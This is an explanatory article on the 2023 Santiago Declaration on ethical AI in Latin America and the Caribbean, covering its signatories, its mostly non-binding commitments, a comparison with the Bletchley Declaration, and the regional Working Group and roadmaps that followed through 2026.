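# The Santiago Declaration on Ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean (2023)

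## What is the Santiago Declaration, and who signed it?

The Santiago Declaration is a statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that ministers and senior officials from 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed in Santiago, Chile, on 24 October 2023. Its full title, in English, is "Santiago Declaration to promote ethical artificial intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean". The countries' representatives signed it during a two-day meeting that Chile's science ministry organised with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and with CAF, a regional development bank. In the declaration, the governments endorse UNESCO's principles for ethical AI, agree to study whether they need new laws, and set up a Working Group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI.

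The Santiago Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. The Spanish text, the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, has four pages, with fourteen paragraphs of preamble, eleven proclamations and a short list of decisions. It has no clause on ratification or entry into force, through which states usually bind themselves to a treaty.

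*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) dates the start of regional AI governance in Latin America to this declaration. That is fair if regional governance means ministerial meetings devoted to AI. But the region's governments had worked together on digital policy since 2005 through eLAC, a shared digital agenda whose secretariat is ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. ECLAC's head, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, said in an ECLAC press release that this work already dealt with data privacy and bias in algorithmic decisions.

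eLAC is also the reason why two documents share one name. Its ministerial conference met in Santiago on 7 and 8 November 2024 and issued a text of its own, the *Santiago Declaration* (2024) of the Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean. That one concerns digital policy at large, from rural internet access to digital security, and its main decision was to adopt the eLAC agenda for the years to 2026. The AI declaration of 2023 belongs to a different series of meetings, which the OECD's database entry *Declaración de Santiago* follows through Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024 to Santo Domingo in June 2026.

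### The co-organisers: UNESCO and CAF

Most of the ethics in the declaration comes from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021, two years after they had asked the agency's director-general to prepare it. It contains a set of values and principles, followed by eleven policy areas that include data, gender, the environment, education and labour. UNESCO chose not to give a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, the Recommendation loosely covers systems that process data in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", from research to dismantling. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", each through its own laws and institutions. The Santiago Declaration, which endorses the Recommendation, is also non-binding.

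The signatories also undertake to consider two tools that UNESCO built to put the UNESCO Recommendation into practice. The first is a questionnaire about a country, which UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, sets out in full. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, with help from a national team drawn from government, universities, civil society and business. The questions fall under five headings: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Some questions concern whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service, and whether the national AI strategy, if there is one, has a budget. Other items are statistics, such as spending on research. The assessment produces a report on where the country stands and a plan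 for strengthening its institutions. UNESCO allows comparison between countries so that they can learn from one another, but it does not intend the results as a ranking.

The other tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is used to assess a particular AI system. It is mainly for officials who buy such systems for the state, although companies can use it too. The officials first describe the system and its purpose, and ask whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve that purpose. A system meant for social scoring or mass surveillance fails at this stage. For each of UNESCO's principles, the officials then record what safeguards exist and what good or harm the system may do where it will be used.

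Buyers often won't know the answers, because someone else designed the product. An office that wants image recognition trained on its own pictures can answer most of the privacy questions itself, while one that does not own the data can ask the bidders and use their replies to choose a supplier. UNESCO advises officials to start the assessment while the project is being designed, return to it at intervals once the system is running, and publish it.

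CAF's presence needs more explanation because banks don't usually work on ethics. According to CAF's *Who we are*, it dates from 1970 and belongs to 23 countries (21 in the region, plus Spain and Portugal) and 13 private banks, though the same page elsewhere gives 24 member countries. In 2024 it approved almost 16 billion dollars of operations. In the preamble, the ministers mention its work in recent years helping governments, at their request, to design national AI policies. Its president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, spoke in Santiago of AI as a tool for economic development and for closing gaps in education, employment and digital access, which are ordinary aims for a development bank. In the closing lines, the ministers thank CAF and UNESCO for their technical and financial support for the meeting.

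### The researchers' declaration in Montevideo

Six of the declaration's eight footnotes cite documents from the United Nations system, including UNESCO's. The other two cite the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America, a letter that AI researchers had published in Uruguay seven months earlier.

The letter came out of Khipu, a week of advanced lectures and training for the region's AI researchers, held at Uruguay's Universidad de la República from 6 to 10 March 2023. According to KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), the organisers had sent participants a short survey asking why Latin American cultural diversity matters for AI. Most replied that the region generates data for AI but has too small a part in developing it. The survey prompted the letter, which its backers presented at the closing ceremony. Fundación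 Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights group, counted more than 100 supporters a few days later, and KHIPU gives a final figure of over 200. They included the prominent computer scientists Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Moshe Vardi, and Latin American researchers such as Luciana Benotti of Córdoba and Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey.

The ministers adopted, almost word for word, the demand that AI for the region be made with its people, who should take part in research and development and not merely supply raw data or do low-value annotation (manually labelling the data AI systems learn from). They changed "Latin Americans" to "people of the region", which includes the Caribbean, and added a reference to national and regional priorities and capacities.

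The second borrowed passage changed more than the first. The researchers had written that anyone using AI must respect cultural, economic, religious and other differences and must not reinforce stereotypes or deepen inequality. The Santiago Declaration uses the same words in a favorable description of what human rights law and the UNESCO Recommendation already offer, so they no longer state a duty.

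The ministers did not adopt the researchers' boldest proposals. One was to create instruments for detecting dangerous technologies early, and even for suspending their use where the risks were unacceptable. The other was to set clear criteria for classifying AI systems by risk. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* highlights the lack of risk categories as a difference from the European Union's AI Act and from the African Union's and Southeast Asia's frameworks.

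### Chile as host

Chile had both a diplomatic and a domestic motive for calling the meeting. Diplomatically, it wanted to give the region a common voice in global talks on AI. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said she hoped Chile would speak for the region, in a ministry press release of 23 October carried by the Chilean outlet Mediabanco (2023). The foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, added that such initiatives would help the region gain sovereignty over its technological capacities.

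A month after taking office in 2023, Etcheverry called back the experts behind Chile's 2021 national AI policy, partly because of public concern about ChatGPT, Mediabanco reported. Her deputy, Carolina Gainza, announced that Chile would present an update of that policy at the October forum, according to *Undersecretary of Science warns of “advances and dangers” of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from CMM, a mathematics centre at the University of Chile.

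The ministry said it wanted to strengthen Chile's position as a regional leader. It pointed to the 2021 policy, one of the first in the region, and to the new Latin American AI Index, in which Chile came first on several measures. The index is weaker evidence than it looks because Chile's own National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produced it, although with backing from ECLAC. Not everyone at the forum thought Chile was so far ahead. On a panel on 24 October, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, director of Inria Chile, the local branch of a French computing institute, called a Chilean law on personal data urgent (Inria Chile, 2023). Rodrigo Durán of CENIA said on the same panel that Chile did not yet have the body of earlier legislation on which Europe was building its AI Act.

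### From forum to signature

Two linked events ran side by side on 23 and 24 October. The Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, at the foreign ministry, was open to companies, academics, members of parliament and civil society. The ministerial summit, which produced the declaration, was for governments. Under the programme, national delegations were to describe their AI policies and concerns about the technology on the first day, then negotiate a joint text that afternoon, with Etcheverry leading. The declaration was signed on the 24th at La Moneda, Chile's presidential palace.

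The delegations almost certainly started from a draft, because an afternoon is very little time for twenty governments to agree on four pages with footnotes to UN resolutions. The official announcements do not name the draft's writers, but the ministers thanked Chile's science and foreign ministries for preparing the meeting, which suggests that much of the drafting happened there.

### The signatories

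On 25 October the government's investment agency published the list of signatories in InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The same twenty names appear in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). Set against the 33 independent states of Latin America and the Caribbean, the list looks like this:

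| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| South America | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay, Venezuela | Bolivia, Guyana |
| Mexico and Central America | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico | Belize, Nicaragua, Panama |
| Caribbean islands | Cuba, Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Dominica, Grenada, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Trinidad and Tobago |

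The list of signatories depends on these announcements because the copy of the declaration in circulation has no signature page. The declaration refers to "the countries signing here" but names only Chile as a signatory, as host and as leader of the Working Group. The two published lists are probably not independent, since the radio station's article draws on material from the science ministry. Still, the list is very likely right, because a government listed by mistake would have had good reason to object.

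The ministry's release of 23 October, published in Mediabanco, lists eighteen countries as present on the opening day, all of the twenty signatories except Cuba and Ecuador. Those two delegations may have arrived late or joined only for the signing, but the announcements include no explanation. Brazil is on both lists.

Larger numbers refer to attendance at the forum. One of the speakers, in *Keynoting the first Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions participants from 23 countries, including people from industry, universities and non-profit organisations as well as officials. That is consistent with twenty signatures. Inria Chile reports that more than 30 countries from the region attended, which would be nearly all of them and is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own count.

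Ten of the thirteen absent states belong to the Caribbean Community, the bloc of mostly English-speaking Caribbean countries. Only four of its independent members signed: Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname. Despite its title, the declaration therefore represents Latin America much better than it does the Caribbean. The announcements give no reason for any of the absences, which were not necessarily all refusals. The declaration from the August 2024 meeting in Cartagena, published by Colombia's digital ministry, MinTIC (2024), lists two of the absent states, Panama and Guyana, among the participants. In it, the ministers stressed the importance of the process begun in Santiago.

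## What does the text say, and how far does it commit its signatories?

Most of the Santiago Declaration explains why the governments care about AI, and only a small part covers what they will do. The opening paragraphs make up about half of the Spanish text from the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe. The proclamations set out what the governments think should happen, and the closing decisions are mainly about the Working Group.

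The ministers open by reaffirming the UN Charter and international human rights law, and add that people have the same rights and duties online as offline. They say AI could make the region's economies more productive, inclusive and sustainable, but that some uses of it put human rights at risk and that people fear for their jobs, privacy and democracy. Without safeguards, they warn, AI can reinforce discrimination and gender bias and deepen inequality within and between countries.

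Much of this is standard. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) found the same ideas in AI texts from the UN, the OECD and other bodies, namely that AI opens a new era, that its spread is inevitable, and that it brings both opportunities and risks. The Santiago ministers are less fatalistic. In paragraph 8 they call states the best-placed actors to set rules for technology, and in paragraph 10 they want governments to consider, in dialogue with the public, what kind of society to build and which rights to protect.

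### UNESCO's principles, and what the ministers added

The ministers list ethical principles twice. Paragraph 9 presents them as the starting point for public policy on AI, and proclamation 2 repeats most of them as points to consider when thinking about new laws. The table compares both lists with the ten principles of the UNESCO Recommendation.

| Principle in the UNESCO Recommendation | Paragraph 9 | Proclamation 2 |
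|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and security | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Sustainability | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy and data protection | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight and determination | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency and explainability | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility and accountability | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness and literacy | Yes | Yes |
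| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Yes | Yes, with "intelligent" governance added |
| *Not separate principles in UNESCO's list* | Gender equality, accessibility, information security | Inclusion, gender diversity, cultural diversity, accessibility |

The declaration includes all ten principles of the UNESCO Recommendation, as *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* also notes. The Recommendation already covers the concerns behind the added principles. Gender has its own policy area, accessibility and cultural diversity come under fairness, and protection against attacks on AI systems comes under safety and security. The ministers made these concerns separate principles.

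Proclamation 2 of the declaration replaces the gender equality of paragraph 9 with gender diversity, which is a different idea, and omits information security. These changes may come from bargaining between delegations or from haste.

More significantly, the ministers copied UNESCO's headings but left out the rules under them. Under proportionality, UNESCO rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and wants a human to make the final decision when the effects would be hard to reverse. Under transparency, it says people should be told when an algorithm has informed a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to get the reasons and appeal to a staff member who can correct it. Under accountability, UNESCO says whistle-blowers should be protected.

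The declaration contains none of these rules. It refers to them only indirectly, through proclamation 1, where the countries undertake to take UNESCO's principles and policy areas into account. An official who wants to know what the Santiago principles mean in practice therefore also has to read the UNESCO Recommendation.

### Concerns particular to the region

In paragraph 2, partly borrowed from the Montevideo researchers, the ministers object to the region's place in the AI industry as a supplier of raw data and cheap annotation. In paragraph 14 they make a similar complaint about politics, writing that developing countries have been absent or poorly represented in the bodies that govern technology worldwide. They credit the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation in a footnote, and UNESCO had made much the same point in 2021 about poorer countries in the debate on AI ethics.

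In Proclamation 8, the ministers say the region's countries should benefit from coordinated positions on AI, with the aim of "autonomy and independence" in their decisions. The ministers don't explain how twenty governments would reach a common position, or what would happen if they disagreed.

Proclamations 9 to 11 are more practical. The ministers want conditions that favour home-grown solutions ("soluciones endógenas"), better and more representative training data, and shared infrastructure and computing power. These aims depend on one another. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, systems trained on Western data often fit local conditions badly, and many research institutions cannot afford to train a leading model. Countries that pooled data and computing power could attempt models that none of them could afford alone. But the ministers set no budget for this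 and named no site.

Proclamation 5 is cautious about protecting workers. The ministers call it a priority to monitor AI's effects on employment and to think about forms of protection "in case they are justified", above all for young and vulnerable people. The earlier Montevideo Declaration, written by researchers, went further. The text published by Fundación Vía Libre asks for proactive and effective measures against unemployment and insecure work, and for productivity gains to bring better working conditions. Monitoring first is reasonable where governments have little evidence, and in proclamation 7 the ministers call for better data on AI's social effects. But they don't say how much harm would justify stepping in.

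The Spanish text says little about preserving indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage, although *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* credits the declaration with emphasizing both. It mentions indigenous peoples once, in paragraph 6, among the groups that access to digital technology should empower. The ministers do want the region's cultures to shape its AI, but the Montevideo researchers were the ones who wrote about cultural heritage.

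### How strong are the commitments?

The verbs are the best guide to how much the governments promised. The table gives the main wording of each proclamation, in translation.

| | Subject | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI policies and UNESCO's tools | Countries "will take into account" (*tendrán en cuenta*) |
| 2 | New laws | Countries "agree to begin an analysis" (*acuerdan iniciar un análisis*) |
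| 3 | Public understanding and skills | "It is fundamental" (*resulta fundamental*) |
| 4 | Inclusion and gender equity | "That countries promote" (*promuevan*) |
| 5 | Effects on workers | "It is a priority to monitor" (*es prioritario monitorear*) |
| 6 | Investment | "It is also fundamental to encourage" (*también es fundamental incentivar*) |
| 7 | Knowledge of AI's effects | Countries "should deepen" (*deberían ahondar*) |
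| 8 | Coordinated positions | That countries "may benefit" (*puedan beneficiarse*) |
| 9 | Conditions for innovation | "It is indispensable to ensure" (*resulta indispensable asegurar*) |
| 10 | Data | "It is positive to strengthen" (*resulta positivo fortalecer*) |
| 11 | Shared computing | "It is advisable to promote" (*es conveniente promover*) |

The governments plainly state that they will do something in only the first two of the declaration's eleven points. The other nine express opinions or wishes, some of them mild. One, for example, calls it "positive" to improve data, which doesn't commit the governments to improving it.

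Even the first two require little. A government can take UNESCO's principles into account and then decide against them. The signatories also say in the same proclamation that they will promote outside groups' participation in making AI policy, but they don't say which groups or at what stage.

Proclamation 2 is the closest the ministers come to legislation, and in it they agree only to begin an analysis. The Spanish phrase "frente a la necesidad" is slightly ambiguous. It could mean that they will study whether new legal frameworks are necessary, or that they accept the need and will study how to meet it. Under either reading, a government could comply by appointing a committee. Brazil had arguably complied before the meeting, because its Congress already had an AI bill under consideration.

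The same proclamation contains one bold phrase. The ministers refer to controlling AI's risks through *ex ante* regulation, meaning rules that apply before a system causes harm, such as a compulsory assessment before launch, rather than holding someone liable afterwards. But they mention it only as something for the analysis to balance, apparently against innovation. The sentence breaks off before naming the other side, but the fragment that follows mentions innovation.

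Paragraph 11 has a similar weakness. The ministers recognise that companies, public bodies and research institutions all have a duty to respect human rights. They call due diligence (looking for a system's harmful effects, then preventing, reducing or repairing them) a minimum ethical framework. But the due diligence is to follow each country's own legislation, so the minimum can differ across the region and is only as strong as national law. The paragraph sets no standard for countries that have no such law.

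The document's firmest wording is about administration. In the closing decisions, each country commits to naming a focal point, the official who will represent it in the Working Group. This is the only specific act for which the ministers use the verb "to commit" (*comprometer*).

CEDIA's *Declarations of Santiago*, a database entry from Ecuador's academic network, classes the document as "politically-binding". The term is fair if it means that a signatory that ignores the declaration may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty. Signatories are bound to very little, however, as the entry lists only two resulting commitments, a meeting of the Working Group and a possible request for UNESCO and CAF to keep supporting it.

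### An illustration: police facial recognition

Suppose a signatory country's interior ministry plans to connect street cameras in the capital to facial recognition software so that the police can find wanted people. Fundación Vía Libre reported in March 2023 that several cities in the region had already used facial recognition in public spaces, and described it as a risk to the population.

Under proclamation 1 of the declaration, the ministry's officials should take account of UNESCO's principles. They should therefore ask whether the cameras are a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, whether the software has a sound scientific basis, and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. They should also assess the effect on privacy, decide who is responsible for errors, and consider using the Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO's rule against mass surveillance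 could be a serious obstacle to the plan.

A determined government could still go ahead. It could argue that looking for a short list of suspects is not mass surveillance, even though the cameras would have to scan everyone who walked past. It could consider an Ethical Impact Assessment and decide against doing one. If it did one and the results were bad, the declaration would not oblige it to publish them or cancel the contract. The company selling the software would have to meet only the due diligence rules in national law, if any.

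Someone the police stopped by mistake could not bring a claim under the declaration either. They would have to rely on the constitution, a national privacy law or the human rights treaties the state had already joined, none of which depend on the declaration.

The declaration would be more useful to people trying to stop the plan politically. A member of parliament or a journalist could point to the government's signature and ask to see the assessment. They would have a stronger argument if the declaration had risk categories. Under a system like the EU's AI Act, which has a category for unacceptable risks, the government would first have to say which category its cameras belonged in.

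### What the ministers left out, and the contrast with Bletchley

The declaration has no list of banned uses, no deadline for legislation and no body with power to check on governments or companies. It does not require signatories to report on their actions. It also does not mention catastrophic risk or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable AI systems.

That last subject was central to another declaration eight days later. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a statement on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Its signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about losing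 control of systems that do not follow human intentions. They said companies building frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing.

Brazil and Chile, both among the twenty signatories on InvestChile's list, were the only two of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean to take part in the meeting on the most powerful AI systems and join its Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government's page, updated in February 2025, lists only New Zealand as a later addition. The region's low participation is good evidence for the ministers' complaint in paragraph 14.

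The Bletchley Declaration is no stricter than the Santiago Declaration, as neither contains bans, legislative deadlines or penalties. It mentions the digital divide and help for developing countries but, unlike the Santiago Declaration, does not mention job losses or the people who label data. Brazil and Chile could sign both without contradicting themselves.

The Santiago Declaration doesn't mention loss of control, probably in part because of its main source, the 2021 UNESCO Recommendation, which predates ChatGPT by a year. The Recommendation's principle on human oversight treats giving up control as a choice that people may make in limited contexts for the sake of efficiency. It doesn't deal with what worried the Bletchley signatories, a system that escapes control without anyone having chosen to give it up. The Santiago ministers come closest to this in paragraph 10, where they admit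 that many scenarios are "still unthought of" and want governments to study possible ones with scientists. A government could use that paragraph to take up catastrophic risk, although the paragraph doesn't mention it.

### Was soft wording a mistake?

The best argument for the soft wording is that the signatories have very different ideas about courts, privacy and the power of the state. Cuba and Venezuela signed alongside Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay, and a ban on some kinds of surveillance would probably have kept some governments from signing. Natorski describes how governments had already argued over this when they negotiated the UNESCO Recommendation. Many wanted to keep the regulation of AI to themselves, and Russia and Iran tried to obstruct the talks. Natorski also finds that in most international work on AI, states keep the final say over what they negotiate and how they carry it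 out. Southeast Asia's guide on AI, for example, leaves member states' own laws in place.

Experience with a binding text also supports a non-binding approach. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, all signatories in Santiago, took part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty open to countries outside Europe. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, none of the five had signed it by July 2025. If the countries meeting in Santiago had insisted on a treaty, they might well have reached no agreement.

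The declaration was easy to agree to because it is voluntary. UNESCO's member states, including the governments that met in Santiago, had adopted the same ten principles two years earlier, also on a voluntary basis. Signing up to them again added little for people already living with a harmful system. Fundación Vía Libre pointed out in 2023 that most countries in the region had no defined AI strategy, which left their people exposed to problematic uses. The analysis has no end date, so they could face a long wait.

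The ministers could also have asked for more without writing a treaty, for example by setting a date for each country to publish the analysis it had agreed to begin. The public would then at least have known which governments had done the work. Cuba and Chile could still have reached opposite conclusions about what laws they needed, without giving up any control over their legislation.

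## What became of the regional council it proposed?

The regional council almost certainly does not exist. The ministers created a Working Group in Santiago to prepare it, then made that group permanent at their next two summits instead of establishing the council. It is less clear whether they have given up on the council for good.

### The decisions of 2023

The Spanish text from the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe mentions the council twice, in the opening lines about the purpose of the meeting and in the closing decisions. In those decisions, the ministers approve a Working Group "with a view to" (*con miras a*) setting up an intergovernmental council on AI under the UNESCO Recommendation. The stated purpose was to strengthen the region's capacities in AI.

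The governments agreed to create the group, but the phrase "with a view to" made the council only an intention. They gave no date and didn't say who would sit on the council, how it would make decisions or who would pay for it, so it could have been anything from a yearly meeting of ministers to an organisation with its own staff.

The Santiago Declaration was more definite about the Working Group than about the council. It named Chile to lead the group, asked Chile to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024, and committed each country to naming a focal point. On outside support, the countries agreed only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to help the group for two years. Both organizations did help, and they were still backing the process in June 2026, eight months after the two years would have ended.

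It is unclear when the group first met. By August 2024 ministers were referring to the group and to a regional roadmap in preparation, so the focal points had probably met or at least begun working together remotely by then.

CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), dated 13 March 2024, describes a different body, though it could be mistaken for evidence of an earlier meeting. That body was an AI group within eLAC, the older regional digital agenda of ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish). Chile's science ministry coordinated it with CENIA, the Chilean AI centre, and AGESIC, Uruguay's digital-government agency. The group was a forum for technical debate on designing AI policies, and was due to finish at eLAC's ministerial conference in late 2024. For some months, then, Chile was leading one regional working group on AI and helping to lead another.

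### Cartagena, August 2024

Colombia called the next ministerial meeting, held in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, outside the numbered series in which Santiago was the first summit and Montevideo the second. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) of the Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe recalls the Santiago process, mentioning the Working Group and the roadmap but not the council.

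The OECD's policy database entry, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026), lists ministers and senior officials from seventeen countries as signatories. Fourteen of these countries had also signed in Santiago, and the other three, Curaçao, Guyana and Panama, were new. Six Santiago signatories were missing: El Salvador, Jamaica, Mexico, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Venezuela. These changes show how much the membership could vary between meetings when no body had fixed members, but the six had not necessarily left the Santiago process, because Colombia's meeting was separate.

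Cuba signed with a reservation about paragraph 4, in which the ministers acknowledged the support of UNESCO, CAF, the European Union, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Organization of American States and ECLAC. Cuba objected in a footnote that the paragraph included organisations that do not represent all the region's countries, but it did not name them. The most likely ones are the Inter-American Development Bank, to which Cuba does not belong, and the Organization of American States, in which it does not participate. Cuba had already accepted UNESCO and CAF as partners in Santiago, so it was probably not objecting to them.

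The dispute was over an acknowledgement, not AI. But a council would have needed money and a secretariat, and Cuba's footnote suggests that it would have been hard to get every member to accept some of the obvious backers.

### Montevideo, October 2024

At the second summit, on 3 and 4 October 2024, ministers made the Working Group a permanent space for dialogue that would meet regularly. They did so in the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades sobre la Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial, a government text separate from the letter that AI researchers had published in the same city in March 2023. The declaration recalls the group's creation in Santiago and praises its work, but does not mention the council.

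The group was to write its own terms of reference, coordinate the work on the roadmap and propose later revisions. Uruguay took over the leadership from Chile and was to settle questions of procedure. UNESCO and CAF offered to continue as the group's technical secretariat and to provide technical and financial help. The ministers also decided to hold the summits every year.

These decisions gave the group most of what a modest council would have had: a leader, a secretariat, a list of tasks and a yearly meeting of ministers to report to. But the group had little decision-making power. Ministers kept the power to approve roadmaps, and the group remained a forum for officials to talk and organise joint work.

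The preamble contains two possible reasons for avoiding anything stronger, though the ministers did not connect either with the council. They stressed each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests, priorities and circumstances, but added that regional and global governance mattered too. They also wanted to avoid duplicating existing efforts, and in the decisions they asked for coordination with eLAC and Red GEALC, a network of the region's digital-government agencies.

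The declaration does not list the countries at the summit. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), a Dominican news report, says 20 countries attended and unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the next one. That is the same number as in Santiago, but after the changes in Cartagena they may not have been the same countries.

Argentina is the most doubtful case. Javier Milei became its president two months after the Santiago summit, and his government has been wary of international agreements. Yet Argentina was on the Cartagena list in August 2024, so the change of government had not by itself ended its participation. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from an Ibero-American alliance on AI in November 2026,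 but that was two years later and in a different forum, so it is poor evidence of what Argentina did in Montevideo.

### The missing summit of 2025

The ministers missed their own schedule the first time, because no summit took place in 2025. On 15 September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) reported that one was planned for 2 and 3 October. It opened on 25 June 2026, almost nine months late.

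The postponement must have come at short notice, since the plan was still in place seventeen days before the opening. The organisers do not seem to have given a public reason.

The delay also held up the Working Group's work. The group was supposed to check progress on the roadmap twice a year, but it needed a summit to endorse any revision. The twelve-month roadmap expired in October 2025, and ministers did not approve a new one until June 2026. In the meantime, officials could continue unfinished projects but had no new mandate.

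### Santo Domingo, June 2026

At the third summit the ministers went a little further than in Montevideo and made the Working Group a permanent coordination body, according to the OECD's summary of the text they adopted, *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The group is to monitor the new roadmap, update the planned outputs from time to time, and coordinate with other regional and international networks. The change from "space for dialogue" to "coordination body" may make little practical difference, because the group had been coordinating the first roadmap since 2024.

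The ministers also made the summits annual, as they had already done in Montevideo. The Dominican Republic became chair of the group for 2026–2027, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported. So far, the chair has always gone to the host of the latest summit. This arrangement is simple, but a late summit probably delays the handover.

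More than 20 countries took part, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article from the science news service SciDev.Net. Participation has therefore held up since 2023, at least in numbers, but a country-by-country comparison is possible only between Santiago and Cartagena.

Despertar Matinal's *Más de 20 naciones aprueban la Declaración Ministerial de Santo Domingo* (2026), published on 4 October, also names Santo Domingo. It concerns another meeting of more than 20 nations, on digital government, and has no bearing on the Working Group's status.

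### What the roadmaps promised, and what came of them

The group's roadmaps set out its work. The first is the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) of the Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The focal points prepared it, and the ministers approved it in Montevideo. It has five lines of action and eleven products, all due within twelve months except the recommendations on training data, which the focal points expected to take longer.

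The focal points chose the products partly by whether they were feasible and whether technical assistance was available. UNESCO and CAF were to provide both the assistance and money, so they must have had considerable influence over the list. One stated purpose of the roadmap was to guide their support.

The table shows the eleven products beside the main outputs that the OECD lists for 2026–2027. It groups the new outputs by subject because the OECD does not assign them to particular lines of action.

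| Line of action | Products promised for 2024–2025 | Outputs planned for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Map of AI rules and governance in the region; method for designing and supervising AI rules; subgroup on AI and disinformation | Regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI; rapid-response playbook |
| Skills and the future of work | Framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders | None named |
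| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchange on women in AI, with a guide for policymakers; study of racism and discrimination in public security | Open online course on gender and AI |
| Environment and climate | Guide to using AI for disaster risk and conservation; study of AI's environmental risks | None named |
| Infrastructure | Study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on data for training algorithms | Regional data infrastructure standard; studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out uses of data) |

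Eight of the eleven products from the first roadmap are documents, and the exchange on women in AI was also to produce a guide. Only the disinformation subgroup and the workshops consist entirely of meetings.

The study of racism in public security was to look at bias in AI that police and other security services use, with attention to gender, ethnicity and poverty. People opposing facial recognition cameras could use such a study. The method for designing AI rules was to come with annual reports on how the region was using UNESCO's tools, the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment. The Santiago Declaration requires no reporting, so these reports would be the closest thing to a check on its signatories.

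The roadmap shows slow progress in other areas. In 2023 the ministers had called shared computing power advisable. A year later they ordered a study of how much computing power the region needs, which existing projects could help and how countries might pay for it. The study was a sensible first step because, according to the roadmap, the region has few computing centres and little investment in cloud computing. But after twelve months, it could at best have given governments a basis for deciding whether to build anything.

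It is unclear how much of this they delivered. In Santo Domingo the ministers welcomed the results of the first roadmap, which, according to the OECD's summary, had "enabled progress in developing regional instruments". The summary doesn't name any finished products, and "progress" could mean a published guide or an unfinished draft, so it doesn't show which of the eleven exist.

Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* (2025) describes an online UNESCO course on regulating AI in Latin America, held from 19 to 28 November 2025. The course resembles the workshops for government leaders, but Digital Watch does not link it to the roadmap, and UNESCO trains officials in many countries anyway.

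The ministers presented the second roadmap as a move from planning to implementation, again over twelve months, but several of its outputs continue subjects from the first. The clearest example is the new group of disinformation specialists. In 2024 the ministers had approved a subgroup in which national institutions would exchange good practices and develop joint measures against AI-amplified disinformation, especially around elections. The specialists may be building on what that subgroup achieved, or the ministers may be trying again because it achieved little.

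The new group will have a wider membership. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* describes it as a mix of technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations, who will monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the region's frequent elections and heavy use of social networks leave it increasingly exposed to disinformation.

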